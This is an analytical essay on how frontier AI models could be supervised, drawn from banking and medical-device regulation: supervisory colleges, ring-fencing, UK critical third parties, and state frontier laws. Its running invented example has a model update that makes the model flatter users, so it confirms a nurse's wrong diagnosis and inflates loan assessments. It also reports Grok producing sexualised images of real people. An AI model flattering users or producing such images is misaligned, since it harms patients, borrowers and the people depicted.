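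The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed most of the limits on the umbrella supervisor. The Federal Reserve can now examine a securities or insurance unit without first finding a special reason, although it must notify and consult the unit's own regulator, use existing reports where it can and avoid duplicating work. Partly in response to the near-collapse of the insurer AIG, Congress also created a council of regulators that can place a large financial company under Federal Reserve supervision even if it owns no bank. Congress kept the functional regulators in their roles after the crisis but abandoned the idea that the umbrella supervisor should mostly stay out of the businesses they oversee.

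A similar law for AI would let banking, medical and transport regulators lead, while a central model regulator read their reports and stepped in only when it had a particular reason to worry. This might work less well than it did in banking. The SEC could see a stockbroker's whole business in its books, but a medical authority that inspects the software company behind the triage tool will not find the most important component, the model, because the developer has it.

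### How financial regulators apply existing rules to AI

Banks relied on statistical models long before they had chatbots, and their supervisors have detailed expectations for those models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued revised guidance that replaces a 2011 version. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

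Under the new guidance, a bank should judge a model by its complexity, its assumptions and how much depends on it. A model that helps set the bank's capital deserves closer attention than one that sorts internal mail. Before first using a model, the bank normally validates it by checking its design and comparing its outputs with what happened. The bank then monitors the model as customers and markets change. People with enough expertise, independence and authority to force changes should challenge the model throughout. The bank should also consider whether several models share an assumption or a data source that could make them fail together.

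This would suit the German bank's loan assistant well, except that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text or other content, and agentic AI carries out tasks on its own, so the exclusion covers the typical uses of a frontier model. Kelly, in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, reads it more narrowly, as applying only to systems that do not produce quantitative estimates. The footnote contains no such condition, so even a generative loan assistant that scores each applicant seems to fall outside the guidance.

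According to the same footnote, a bank's general risk management should still determine the right controls for excluded tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell likewise concludes that generative AI remains subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that this leaves bankers to work out many of the problems themselves. The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. In April the OCC (2026) announced that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

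The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has taken a broader approach. In June 2026 it consulted on twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI, and it published the final version in October. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the first four practices in the draft concern the whole organisation: strategic direction and oversight, governance and accountability, the inclusion of AI in ordinary risk management, and the ability to adapt. The next six cover the life of an AI system. A firm should assess the system's importance and risk, select it carefully, manage its data, make it explainable, track its performance and ensure that people can oversee it. The last two cover cybersecurity and outside AI suppliers.

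The FSB cannot bind anyone, so the influence of its practices will probably come through national supervisors. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) says the practices bring together expectations already emerging among major financial regulators, and advises firms to compare their arrangements with them and keep a central inventory of their AI systems. The FSB did not design the practices for the risks of frontier models, as the law firm Orrick (2026) notes, although some of them would help firms respond to those risks.

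Experienced financial authorities have thus explained well how a bank should manage a model, but they have been cautious about applying that approach to the most capable models. For now, at least, this weakens the claim that existing rules are ready to use.

### Medicine as a comparison

Finance could be an unusually favourable case for sector-led oversight. Unlike a bank supervisor, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products and does not supervise the hospitals that use them. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Congress excluded some software that only advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves.

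The maker of a device that carries significant risk generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it. By 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, many of them for reading medical images. A maker can also submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a fresh application. This is an unusually practical way to handle software that keeps changing, but it depends on the maker controlling the changes. A software company that builds on someone else's frontier model cannot plan for updates to that model if it does not know they are coming.

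The FDA's quality rules apply to the maker of the finished device, which has to control the quality of what it buys, and not to companies that only make components. A supplier can still give the agency confidential technical information in a "master file", which the FDA consults when it reviews a customer's device and does not show to the customer. An AI developer could do the same for a medical customer, but it has no duty to, and a developer with a small medical business might not bother.

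Medical regulators share financial regulators' main strength, long experience of what harm looks like, and have more power to keep a product off the market, but they have less continuous contact with the organisations that use it. Regulators in many other fields have neither that power nor that contact. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, enforces the law against discrimination in hiring, but it cannot license hiring software. Its investigations mostly begin with complaints, and applicants may never learn that software rejected them. Leading from the sectors would leave such uses with much weaker oversight than banks and medical devices receive.

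### How a sector can reach upstream

The simplest way for a sectoral authority to influence a developer is through the developer's customers. A supervisor can tell banks not to use a model unless the contract gives them notice of changes, test results and a way to end the contract. This works if banks have some bargaining power, but a small bank buying access to a frontier model has very little. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American bank regulators can also examine services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them itself.

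Such dependence is already common. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Britain has a special regime for the most important of these suppliers, known as critical third parties.

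HM Treasury, the finance ministry, decides which suppliers come under the regime. According to its *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), it may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. It normally acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The supplier usually has three months to respond, and the Treasury expects to take about three more months to decide.

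The three regulators then oversee the supplier together. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* lists their main powers, which are to make rules, gather information and take enforcement action, even if the supplier is outside Britain. The supplier must identify and manage the risks to its important services, including risks from its own suppliers and from changes to its technology. It must test how it would cope with severe disruption, rehearse its response to incidents, assess itself regularly, and report serious incidents to the regulators and the financial firms affected. The regulators can also require a report from an outside expert.

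The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered four companies:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA
- Google Cloud EMEA
- Microsoft Ireland Operations
- Oracle Corporation UK

HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* quotes the Treasury's explanation to Parliament that these were the largest cloud providers to British finance. They were an obvious place to start because an outage at one of them could leave many banks unable to serve customers at the same time, which is the danger set out in the statutory test. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had been monitoring reliance on cloud providers since 2018.

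Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI providers as well as the cloud companies. After the July announcement, its chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the four designations and suggested that the government might one day need to add specific AI firms.

That had not happened by early December 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that a second round on 17 November added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. The total is now nine, and none is a specialist AI developer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do develop AI models, but the Treasury chose them for their importance as cloud providers.

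Even a designated developer would face only limited oversight. Nearly all the duties apply only to the supplier's important services to the financial sector. A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties* identifies one exception, a general duty to deal openly and cooperatively with the regulators, which covers everything the supplier does. That duty would help the Bank of England ask questions, but it would not make the Bank responsible for a medical triage tool that ran on the same model. Health and transport regulators would each need a similar regime.

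Oversight also covers only the resilience of those services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Regulators therefore look mainly for services that stop working or that attackers break into. It is much less clear that oversight covers a model that answers every request promptly but has begun to flatter loan officers. The duty to manage changes safely might cover it, but nobody has tested this.

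### Can dozens of authorities examine one model?

The main objection to leading from the sectors is that every authority would have to examine the same model, and few could do it well. If the banking, medical and transport authorities in all 27 EU countries each hired five AI specialists, they would need 405 people, more than eleven times the staff of the AI Office unit that evaluates models. Many of these specialists would repeat one another's work, and a developer might have to answer the same question from 81 authorities.

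Kelly, a former bank regulator who now advises on model risk, thinks the problem is serious even within finance. Vendors do not disclose their training data and algorithms, so banks find it very hard to validate a vendor's AI, yet they remain accountable for its risks. Many banks have found validation burdensome and the results unsatisfactory. Kelly suggests that a non-profit body could examine the proprietary material under strict confidentiality and certify the model. Each bank would then test only its own use of the model. The FDIC consulted on a similar idea in 2020.

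Defenders of sectoral leadership can reply that a regulator often does not need to see inside a product. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the FDA can approve a drug based on trials without a full explanation of its mechanism. Under the American guidance on models, a bank may likewise compare a model with others when it cannot easily examine the underlying theory. Authorities in different sectors would run different trials, so much of their work would not overlap.

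This reply seems right about how to detect harm in a known use. But a drug trial is informative because the pill stays the same afterwards. To get the same benefit from trials of an AI tool, an authority would have to require the tool to keep using a fixed version of the model until someone had tested the next one. Developers often offer fixed versions, but they also retire them, and an old version keeps its weaknesses. The reply also doesn't address dangers inside a developer, such as theft of the model.

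General-purpose chatbots are another gap, because people ask them about money, illness and the law without going through a bank, a doctor or a lawyer. In July 2026 the Mills Review, a study for the FCA of AI in retail finance, recommended that the regulator examine whether such tools should come under financial regulation, as The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026) reported. If the regulators in every sector brought chatbots under their rules, a chatbot's developer would have a different regulator for each subject users raised.

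### The invented example with sectors in the lead

The German bank could find the fault in its loan assistant without access to the model's weights. It could run each of 500 old applications twice, once as written and once with a favourable remark from the loan officer that added no new facts. The two assessments should be almost identical. If the remark raised the scores, the bank would have good evidence of the fault within a day or so and could switch the tool off. A banking supervisor knows enough about loan officers to require this test, which might not occur to someone who evaluates models for hacking abilities.

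The hospital's software company could do the same with old emergency cases, adding a nurse's mistaken guess to half of them. Under EU medical device law, makers of higher-risk software need a certificate from an independent testing organisation and further approval for significant changes. The company must also report any serious incident its tool may have caused, within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if a patient has died. French authorities could then take the tool off the French market.

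But the invented products update automatically, so the bank and the software company might not know there was anything to test. The sectoral authorities would need to have required advance notice of updates, or a fixed version of the model, before the fault appeared. The 15 days would also not begin while the hospital still blamed a staff shortage. And if the German supervisor discovered the fault, it could protect the bank's borrowers, but it would have no authority to make the developer repair the model for the hospital or the chatbot's users.

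## The case for each country or state keeping its own powers

The German supervisor in the invented example has no power over the American developer. One remedy is to put a lead authority over the developer. Another is to give every authority, including the German one, enough power over foreign models that it never has to wait for someone else's decision.

The argument for each country or state keeping its own powers is that the authority that answers to the people harmed should be able to act without another government's consent. If an AI triage tool harms patients in Lyon, French voters will blame French ministers, and the French health system will pay for much of the treatment. An authority in Washington has little to lose, and it may also want to protect the developer's exports. It might still do its job very well, but if it doesn't, French patients cannot vote out the politicians who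 oversee it.

Independent powers also let other authorities step in when a lead authority is slow, mistaken or too close to the industry. British and Dutch savers discovered how much they depended on a foreign supervisor when Icesave, the online branch of an Icelandic bank, failed in 2008. The fourth of the Basel Committee's 1992 standards had already let a host supervisor restrict a foreign bank if it did not trust the bank's home supervisor. Since 2008, some hosts have gone further and imposed local requirements on large foreign banks however good the home supervisor is.

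### Ring-fencing in the United States, the EU and Britain

Before the 2008 crisis, many foreign banks borrowed dollars through their American offices and sent the money to other parts of the group. Some also ran their American businesses with very little capital, because since 2001 the Federal Reserve had accepted the foreign parent's strength as a substitute. When dollars became hard to borrow, the Federal Reserve had to lend heavily to foreign banks' American offices.

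In February 2014 the Federal Reserve adopted a rule to reduce its dependence on foreign banks' home supervisors. A foreign bank with at least $50 billion of American assets outside its branches must put nearly all its American subsidiaries under one local holding company. The holding company must meet American capital and liquidity requirements and pass the Federal Reserve's stress tests, regardless of the home supervisor's view of the group. Branches stay outside the holding company, but the larger banks must also keep some liquid assets in the United States for their branches.

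The European Commission warned in 2013 that other jurisdictions might retaliate. In 2019 the EU adopted a similar rule. A foreign group with two or more banks or investment firms in the EU, and at least €40 billion of assets there, must place them under a single EU parent company. It may have two parent companies if its home country's law requires it to keep some businesses apart. Unlike the American threshold, the European one includes the assets of branches.

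Britain hosts many foreign branches and has been more willing to leave them alone, unless they take deposits from ordinary customers. Under its 2021 policy, the PRA expected a foreign bank to set up a subsidiary if its branch held more than £100 million in the everyday accounts of individuals and small companies, or had more than 5,000 such customers. It also considered how much British deposit insurance might have to pay in total, with a threshold of £500 million. These thresholds follow from the argument about who pays, since the British scheme would have to compensate these customers if the foreign bank failed.

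### Silicon Valley Bank UK

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, opened a London branch in 2012. The branch grew until British policy required it to become a separate company, and in August 2022 it became a subsidiary, Silicon Valley Bank UK.

Seven months later, on Friday 10 March 2023, American authorities closed the parent after a run. British customers withdrew roughly £3 billion from the subsidiary the same day. That evening the Bank of England said it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency. Deposit insurance would have paid most customers up to £85,000 each, leaving them to wait for a liquidator to recover the rest. Many customers were young companies that kept their payroll money there.

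Officials spent the weekend looking for a buyer. Early on Monday the Bank of England used its legal powers over failing British banks to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The subsidiary had about £6.7 billion of deposits and £5.5 billion of loans, and HSBC expected it to have tangible equity of around £1.4 billion. Customers could use their accounts that morning, and the government did not put in any money.

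The experience of depositors at Silicon Valley Bank's branch in the Cayman Islands strengthens the case. The American authorities protected all depositors in the United States, including those above the insurance limit, but not those at the Cayman branch, who became ordinary creditors of the failed bank. The Cayman authorities had no local company to sell and no local capital to draw on. This is about as close as banking comes to a controlled comparison of a branch and a subsidiary in the same failure, although the two differed in size and in the customers they served.

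This case is still easy to overstate. The subsidiary's capital did not stop its customers from panicking, and the Bank of England first planned to put it into insolvency. The outcome depended on a large bank being willing to buy the business over one weekend, and on the business being small enough for that bank to absorb. The advantage of having a local company was that the Bank of England could legally sell it without asking anyone in California.

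### What ring-fencing costs

Suppose a banking group has subsidiaries in three countries, each with €2 billion of spare cash, and customers of one suddenly withdraw €5 billion. The group has enough to pay them, but if the other two countries refuse to release their share, that subsidiary fails. Now suppose the trouble starts at the parent, which draws all €6 billion from its subsidiaries and collapses anyway. In this case, letting cash move freely spreads the failure to three sound subsidiaries. A host supervisor cannot know in advance which case it will face, but the second usually draws more complaints at home.

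This instinct is strong even among euro area countries, which share a supervisor. The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the area's largest banks since 2014, but their subsidiaries must generally still meet requirements country by country. The Eurosystem (2026), made up of the ECB and the euro countries' national central banks, calculated in a response to the European Commission that the lack of cross-border waivers ties up about €230 billion of liquid assets in subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries hold another €150 billion above the minimum, and other rules may prevent some of that from moving too. AFME, a lobby group for large banks, puts the total at more than €225 billion of capital and €250 billion of liquidity.

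These assets still protect the subsidiaries that hold them, but the group cannot use them where it needs them most. The Eurosystem argues that this can make a group more fragile and discourages banks from growing across borders. In *Fireside chat* (2026), Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said that banks make about 80% of their loans to households and firms in their own country, and that less than 2% of deposits are in another country. Ring-fencing is only one cause, as national laws on insolvency and mortgages also differ.

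In April 2026 the ECB (2026) called for capital and liquidity to move freely within banking groups, as if the euro area were a single country. The law already allows supervisors to waive separate liquidity requirements for a cross-border subsidiary if the group as a whole meets them. Banks and supervisors rarely use these waivers, even in some cases that meet the conditions. The law allows waivers of most capital requirements only when the companies involved are in the same country.

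The Eurosystem attributes the deadlock to Europe having centralised supervision while leaving national governments to bear much of the cost of bank failures. Deposit insurance is still national. If a bank needs emergency loans, the national central bank makes them and bears any loss, backed by its government. National authorities are therefore reluctant to let cash leave the country, and the resulting fragmentation makes a common system harder to build. The ECB wants to tackle both problems together, with a timetable for shared deposit insurance and safeguards that would oblige a group to support its subsidiaries under stress. Elderson suggested that the largest international banks could join a common insurance scheme first, which would ease host countries' concerns.

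The Paypers' *EU considers easing duplicated capital rules to unlock lending capacity for banks* reported that a draft from the European Commission would move compliance from subsidiaries to the parent, with formal proposals expected in 2027. For AI, the euro area's experience suggests that appointing a good central regulator will not be enough to make countries give up their own powers. They will want to know who pays when a model that the central regulator considered safe causes harm in their territory.

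### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws aimed at the developers of frontier models. California's governor signed the first in September 2025. New York's law followed in December, but the legislature rewrote it, and the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's law came in July 2026.

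All three put their main duties on "large frontier developers". In California and New York, that means a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

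The laws differ mainly in how quickly the state hears about trouble and who checks the developer's work.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
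| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York put its office inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, and one provision looks like a bank supervisor's rule. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must name the developer's main owners and the people who will answer the office's questions. This requirement is much weaker than a licence because the office does not judge whether the model is safe, but it gives the state named contacts and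 a condition for doing business there.

Illinois requires an audit of whether developers comply with its AI safety law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond California and New York. The audits start in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that legislators in both California and New York removed independent evaluation from earlier drafts. A national limit modelled on either of those laws would have prevented Illinois from trying it. Nobody will know for some years whether the audits find anything useful.

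The states have much less power than the Bank of England had over Silicon Valley Bank UK. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and the penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just falls under these laws, and trivial for the largest developers.

Supporters of national rules worry more about dozens of states making different demands. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that such a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. There is little sign of this yet for frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical plans and transparency reports, so one set of documents will serve both. A developer that reports every incident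 within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's. The problem would become serious if one state required something that another prohibited.

In California and New York, the state agency may also let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law. New York also asks for copies of the reports. The two states would accept another authority's standard but keep the right to enforce it. However, the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of these developers are based, therefore cannot add rules of this kind.

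### Federal attempts to displace state laws

In the summer of 2025, Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. According to CSIS, it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute.

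In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment. For three years, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use or deploy the models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

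According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although Illinois's governor had not yet signed that state's law. Large developers would have federal duties similar to those in the three state laws, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The document also said that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. A state could therefore still take a developer to court, but it could no longer decide what the developer has to do.

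Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the current minimum into "a federal ceiling". The draft's line between development and use would also be hard to apply. If a state prohibited chatbots from encouraging users who talk about suicide, it would call this a rule about use. But developers who had to retrain their models to comply could argue that the state was regulating development. Congress drew a similar boundary in 1999, and American banking regulators took until 2007 to settle it.

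The November 2026 revision of the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, takes the opposite approach to preemption. It would set a federal minimum and create a new office in the Department of Commerce. The federal government could then build the expertise that states lack while Illinois kept its audits. Developers would have less certainty, since any state could still add to their duties. That seems reasonable while nobody knows which duties work, but it will seem less reasonable if states begin to make incompatible demands.

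### How governments responded to Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. Governments in many countries responded within a few weeks, each with the powers it had.

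| Authority | Action in early 2026 | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | Demanded a report from X within 72 hours on 2 January | Could challenge X's legal protection for what users post |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January | Control over internet access in the country |
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue; can ask a court to block a service |
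| California's attorney general | Sent xAI a demand to stop on 16 January | State laws on sexual images and consumer protection |
| European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover under the law on online platforms |
| French prosecutors | Searched X's Paris office on 3 February | Criminal law |

X changed the product quickly. On 9 January it began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok on the network, a step the British government called insulting to victims. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes for any user. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

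These were changes to what the service accepts and where, and X did not announce that it had retrained the underlying model. The changes were also incomplete, since Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement still obtained sexualised images for most of their requests, including when they said that the person had not consented. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

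No one can say which government caused the changes, because so many acted at once and the public was angry too. But the episode is evidence against the view that only a developer's home authority can influence the developer. Indonesia and Malaysia acted within about two weeks, with no office to inspect and no access to the model. They could do so because the images were public and plainly unlawful in those countries. To prove a less obvious fault, authorities would have to investigate first, and a small country that blocks a popular service may harm its own users more than it harms the company.

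### What could serve as a local subsidiary for a model

A model that people use over the internet resembles a bank with no local office. A country could require the developer to appoint a local representative, as the EU does. The representative gives officials a local contact but cannot correct the model. Even X's Paris office, which has staff and documents, does not give French prosecutors control of Grok.

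A closer equivalent would be a separate copy of the model, run in the country by a local company. That company would need the legal right and the technical staff to refuse an update, restore an earlier version, add filters or switch the copy off. It could also keep the service running for a while if the developer failed. The host authority would then have a company in its own territory to which it could give enforceable orders, as the Bank of England did in 2023.

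The nearest existing example is TikTok's recommendation system. A 2024 American law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of TikTok in the United States or see it banned. In January 2026 a joint venture, in which ByteDance kept just under 20%, took over American users' data and the job of retraining and securing the algorithm that chooses their videos. The software company Oracle keeps that algorithm in its American cloud. The arrangement took years of dispute to reach, and few countries have a market large enough to make a company accept similar terms.

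Local copies would have drawbacks much like those of trapped capital. Computing capacity reserved for French users would sit idle at night in France while users elsewhere waited. Each copy would give thieves another set of weights to steal, and a correction that the developer can now make once would have to go through every local company. The host country would also still depend partly on the home government, which could forbid the developer to supply new versions. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked people who were not American citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

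Britain's thresholds for branches suggest a way to limit these costs. A country could let most foreign models in freely and require a locally controlled copy only for a model that supports, say, emergency care or a large share of payments. The EU could require one copy for all its members, just as it requires one parent company for a large foreign bank's European businesses. For less important uses, the developer could instead agree to keep an earlier version available to users in the country for a fixed period and to restore it if the authority asks, which would be cheaper and might work nearly as well.

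### The invented example with local powers

Suppose France requires any model used in emergency care to run as a local copy, and the French company responsible for that copy tests each update for six weeks before installing it. This example sets aside EU law, which might well prevent France from imposing such a rule alone. When the American developer releases the update that makes the model too agreeable, the French hospital keeps using the old version during the tests. If the tests include cases in which a nurse suggests a wrong diagnosis, France rejects the update and no French patient encounters the fault.

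If the tests measure only the tool's average accuracy on written records, the update will probably pass, and the French hospital will get the fault after a six-week delay. During those weeks it will also lack anything useful in the update, such as a security fix. The German bank, which has no local copy, receives the faulty version on the first day. France has no duty under this arrangement to tell Germany why it rejected the update, and may not realise that a German loan assistant uses the same model.

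The chatbot is harder for either country to deal with. Both could threaten to block it, but its excessive flattery is less visible than Grok's images and not clearly illegal, and millions of people use the chatbot without harm.

The new American state laws would be of little help if a hospital in Chicago or New York used the same triage tool. All three laws are about catastrophic risk. California and New York define this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, when a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escapes control. If 60 patients died in 60 hospitals because the model had confirmed a nurse's mistaken assessment in each case, the developer would probably not have to report any of the deaths under these laws. The state attorney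 general would have to rely on older laws, such as consumer protection law, and would first have to discover that the deaths were connected.

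## The case for shared supervision under a lead authority

An investigator could recognize sixty deaths in sixty hospitals as one problem only by having the reports from all the hospitals and knowing that the model they used had changed the week before. Medical authorities can collect the reports, and the developer's supervisor can find out about the change. To do both jobs, a lead authority would need clinicians and credit specialists in every country, and each sectoral authority would need its own model experts. Supporters of shared supervision conclude that neither can do the other's work, so they want a lead authority to oversee the developer, sectoral and national authorities to oversee the uses, and agreed rules on what each must tell the others.

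Pooling information can turn several weak signs into a strong one. If a banking supervisor, a medical authority and an office that handles chatbot complaints each see an odd result by chance in about one week in twenty, each has two or three such weeks a year and would be right to ignore most of them. If the odd results are unrelated, the chance of all three occurring in a given week is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 8,000, which is about once in 150 years. If all three occur just after a model update, the update is the obvious thing to investigate. The real odds would be harder to calculate, since a public holiday can disturb a hospital and a bank at once, but an authority that sees only its own results cannot make even a rough comparison.

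Banking supervisors already worry about AI risks that build up across many institutions. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). ECB president Christine Lagarde said that the growth of AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor such risks. A supervisor could examine each bank separately and approve them all without noticing that they rely on the same model.

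### How a supervisory college works

Bank supervisors usually share oversight of an international group through a supervisory college. BCCI had one from 1987, though it lacked a home supervisor able to oversee the whole group. In November 2008, G20 leaders called for a college for every major cross-border financial institution.

Under the Basel Committee's current guidelines, the home supervisor designs the college and chooses its members. It should consider how much each foreign business matters to the group, measured for example by its share of the group's risk-weighted assets, and how much it matters to the host country. A subsidiary that is tiny within the group may be the largest bank in a small economy. If the home supervisor leaves a host out, it should be ready to explain why and should look for other ways to keep that host informed.

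Large colleges often have two layers. A Canadian bank with large subsidiaries in the United States and Mexico, and small ones in ten other countries, might have a core college of three supervisors and a universal college of thirteen. Members of the universal college mostly learn about the bank's general risk profile and the supervisors' methods. The core college sees more detail and might not share some documents, such as the bank's capital and liquidity plans, with the other members. Supervisors should also consider exchanging their own risk assessments, stress test results, action they have taken against the bank and important findings by auditors.

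The Committee warns that the more members a college has, the less effectively they may share information. Supervisors typically agree to exchange confidential information in pairs, through memoranda of understanding. A college of three has three pairs, but a college of thirteen has 78. Even one member with a reputation for leaks may make the rest hold back.

Colleges generally do not make decisions, because each supervisor remains legally responsible for the businesses it supervises. Members can divide up an examination, but each must still answer for any work it delegates. The review of banks' internal risk models described in the guidelines is banking's closest equivalent to a joint examination of an AI model. When a bank asks to use such a model to calculate its capital requirement, the home and host supervisors can agree on a review plan, split the tasks and discuss the home supervisor's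 draft assessment. The home supervisor also coordinates the college's requests to the bank, so that the bank does not have to answer the same question repeatedly. A similar rule would spare an AI developer some of the burden of dealing with dozens of sectoral authorities.

This arrangement gives the home supervisor much influence, since it picks the members and decides which of them see what. Hosts that distrust the home supervisor may therefore find the college less useful just when they need it. Responsibility is also less clear in an emergency, because the largest banks have separate crisis management groups that plan for their failure. The Committee concedes that it is not always clear when responsibility should pass from the college to the group. Regulators of AI would have to settle this in advance, because a faulty update can reach millions of people within hours.

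### Joint decisions in EU colleges

EU law gives host supervisors a stronger position. Supervisors of a bank's subsidiaries have a right to take part in the college, and so do supervisors in countries where the bank has a significant branch. A host can ask for a branch to be classed as significant if, for example, the branch holds more than 2% of the country's deposits.

Members of an EU college must also try to agree on capital. Each year the home supervisor circulates an assessment of the group's risks, and the supervisors then have four months to reach a joint decision on how much capital the group and its subsidiaries need beyond the legal minimum. A home supervisor might think an extra 2% of risk-weighted assets is enough everywhere, while a host wants 4% because house prices in its country have risen sharply. If they agree on 3%, the decision binds both.

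If the home and host supervisors cannot agree, either can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA) before the four months end. The EBA first tries to help them agree and can then impose a settlement. If neither refers the dispute, the home supervisor decides for the group as a whole and the host decides for its own subsidiary, each after considering the other's views.

The rule for internal risk models is different. The supervisors have six months to agree whether a group may use a model, and if they fail, the home supervisor decides for the whole group unless the EBA has stepped in. The difference makes sense because subsidiaries can easily hold different amounts of capital, but a group that had to run a different risk model in each country could no longer add up its risks on one basis. AI regulators could make the same distinction between a developer's model, which all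 customers share, and the conditions under which a hospital or bank uses it.

The EBA can settle these disputes because EU law binds both sides. The voting members of its board are the heads of the national supervisors, so the parties to a dispute in effect submit to their colleagues. No comparable body can bind both American and European authorities, so any AI college that included both would have no binding mediation.

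### Joint teams in the euro area

The euro area went further in November 2014, when the Single Supervisory Mechanism gave the largest banks a common decision-maker, the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB directly supervises a bank if, for example, its assets exceed €30 billion or it is one of the three most important banks in its country. In late 2022 it supervised 113 banks this way, which held about 85% of the banking system's assets. National authorities supervise the rest, although the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them.

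Each large bank is overseen by a joint team of ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. An ECB official leads the team, normally someone from outside the bank's home country. Before 2014, Italian supervisors were responsible for the banking group UniCredit and German supervisors for its subsidiary in Munich, and the two met in a supervisory college. Since then a single team has covered both. Its German members still contribute their knowledge of German borrowers and German law, but the German authority can no longer impose a different capital requirement on the Munich bank.

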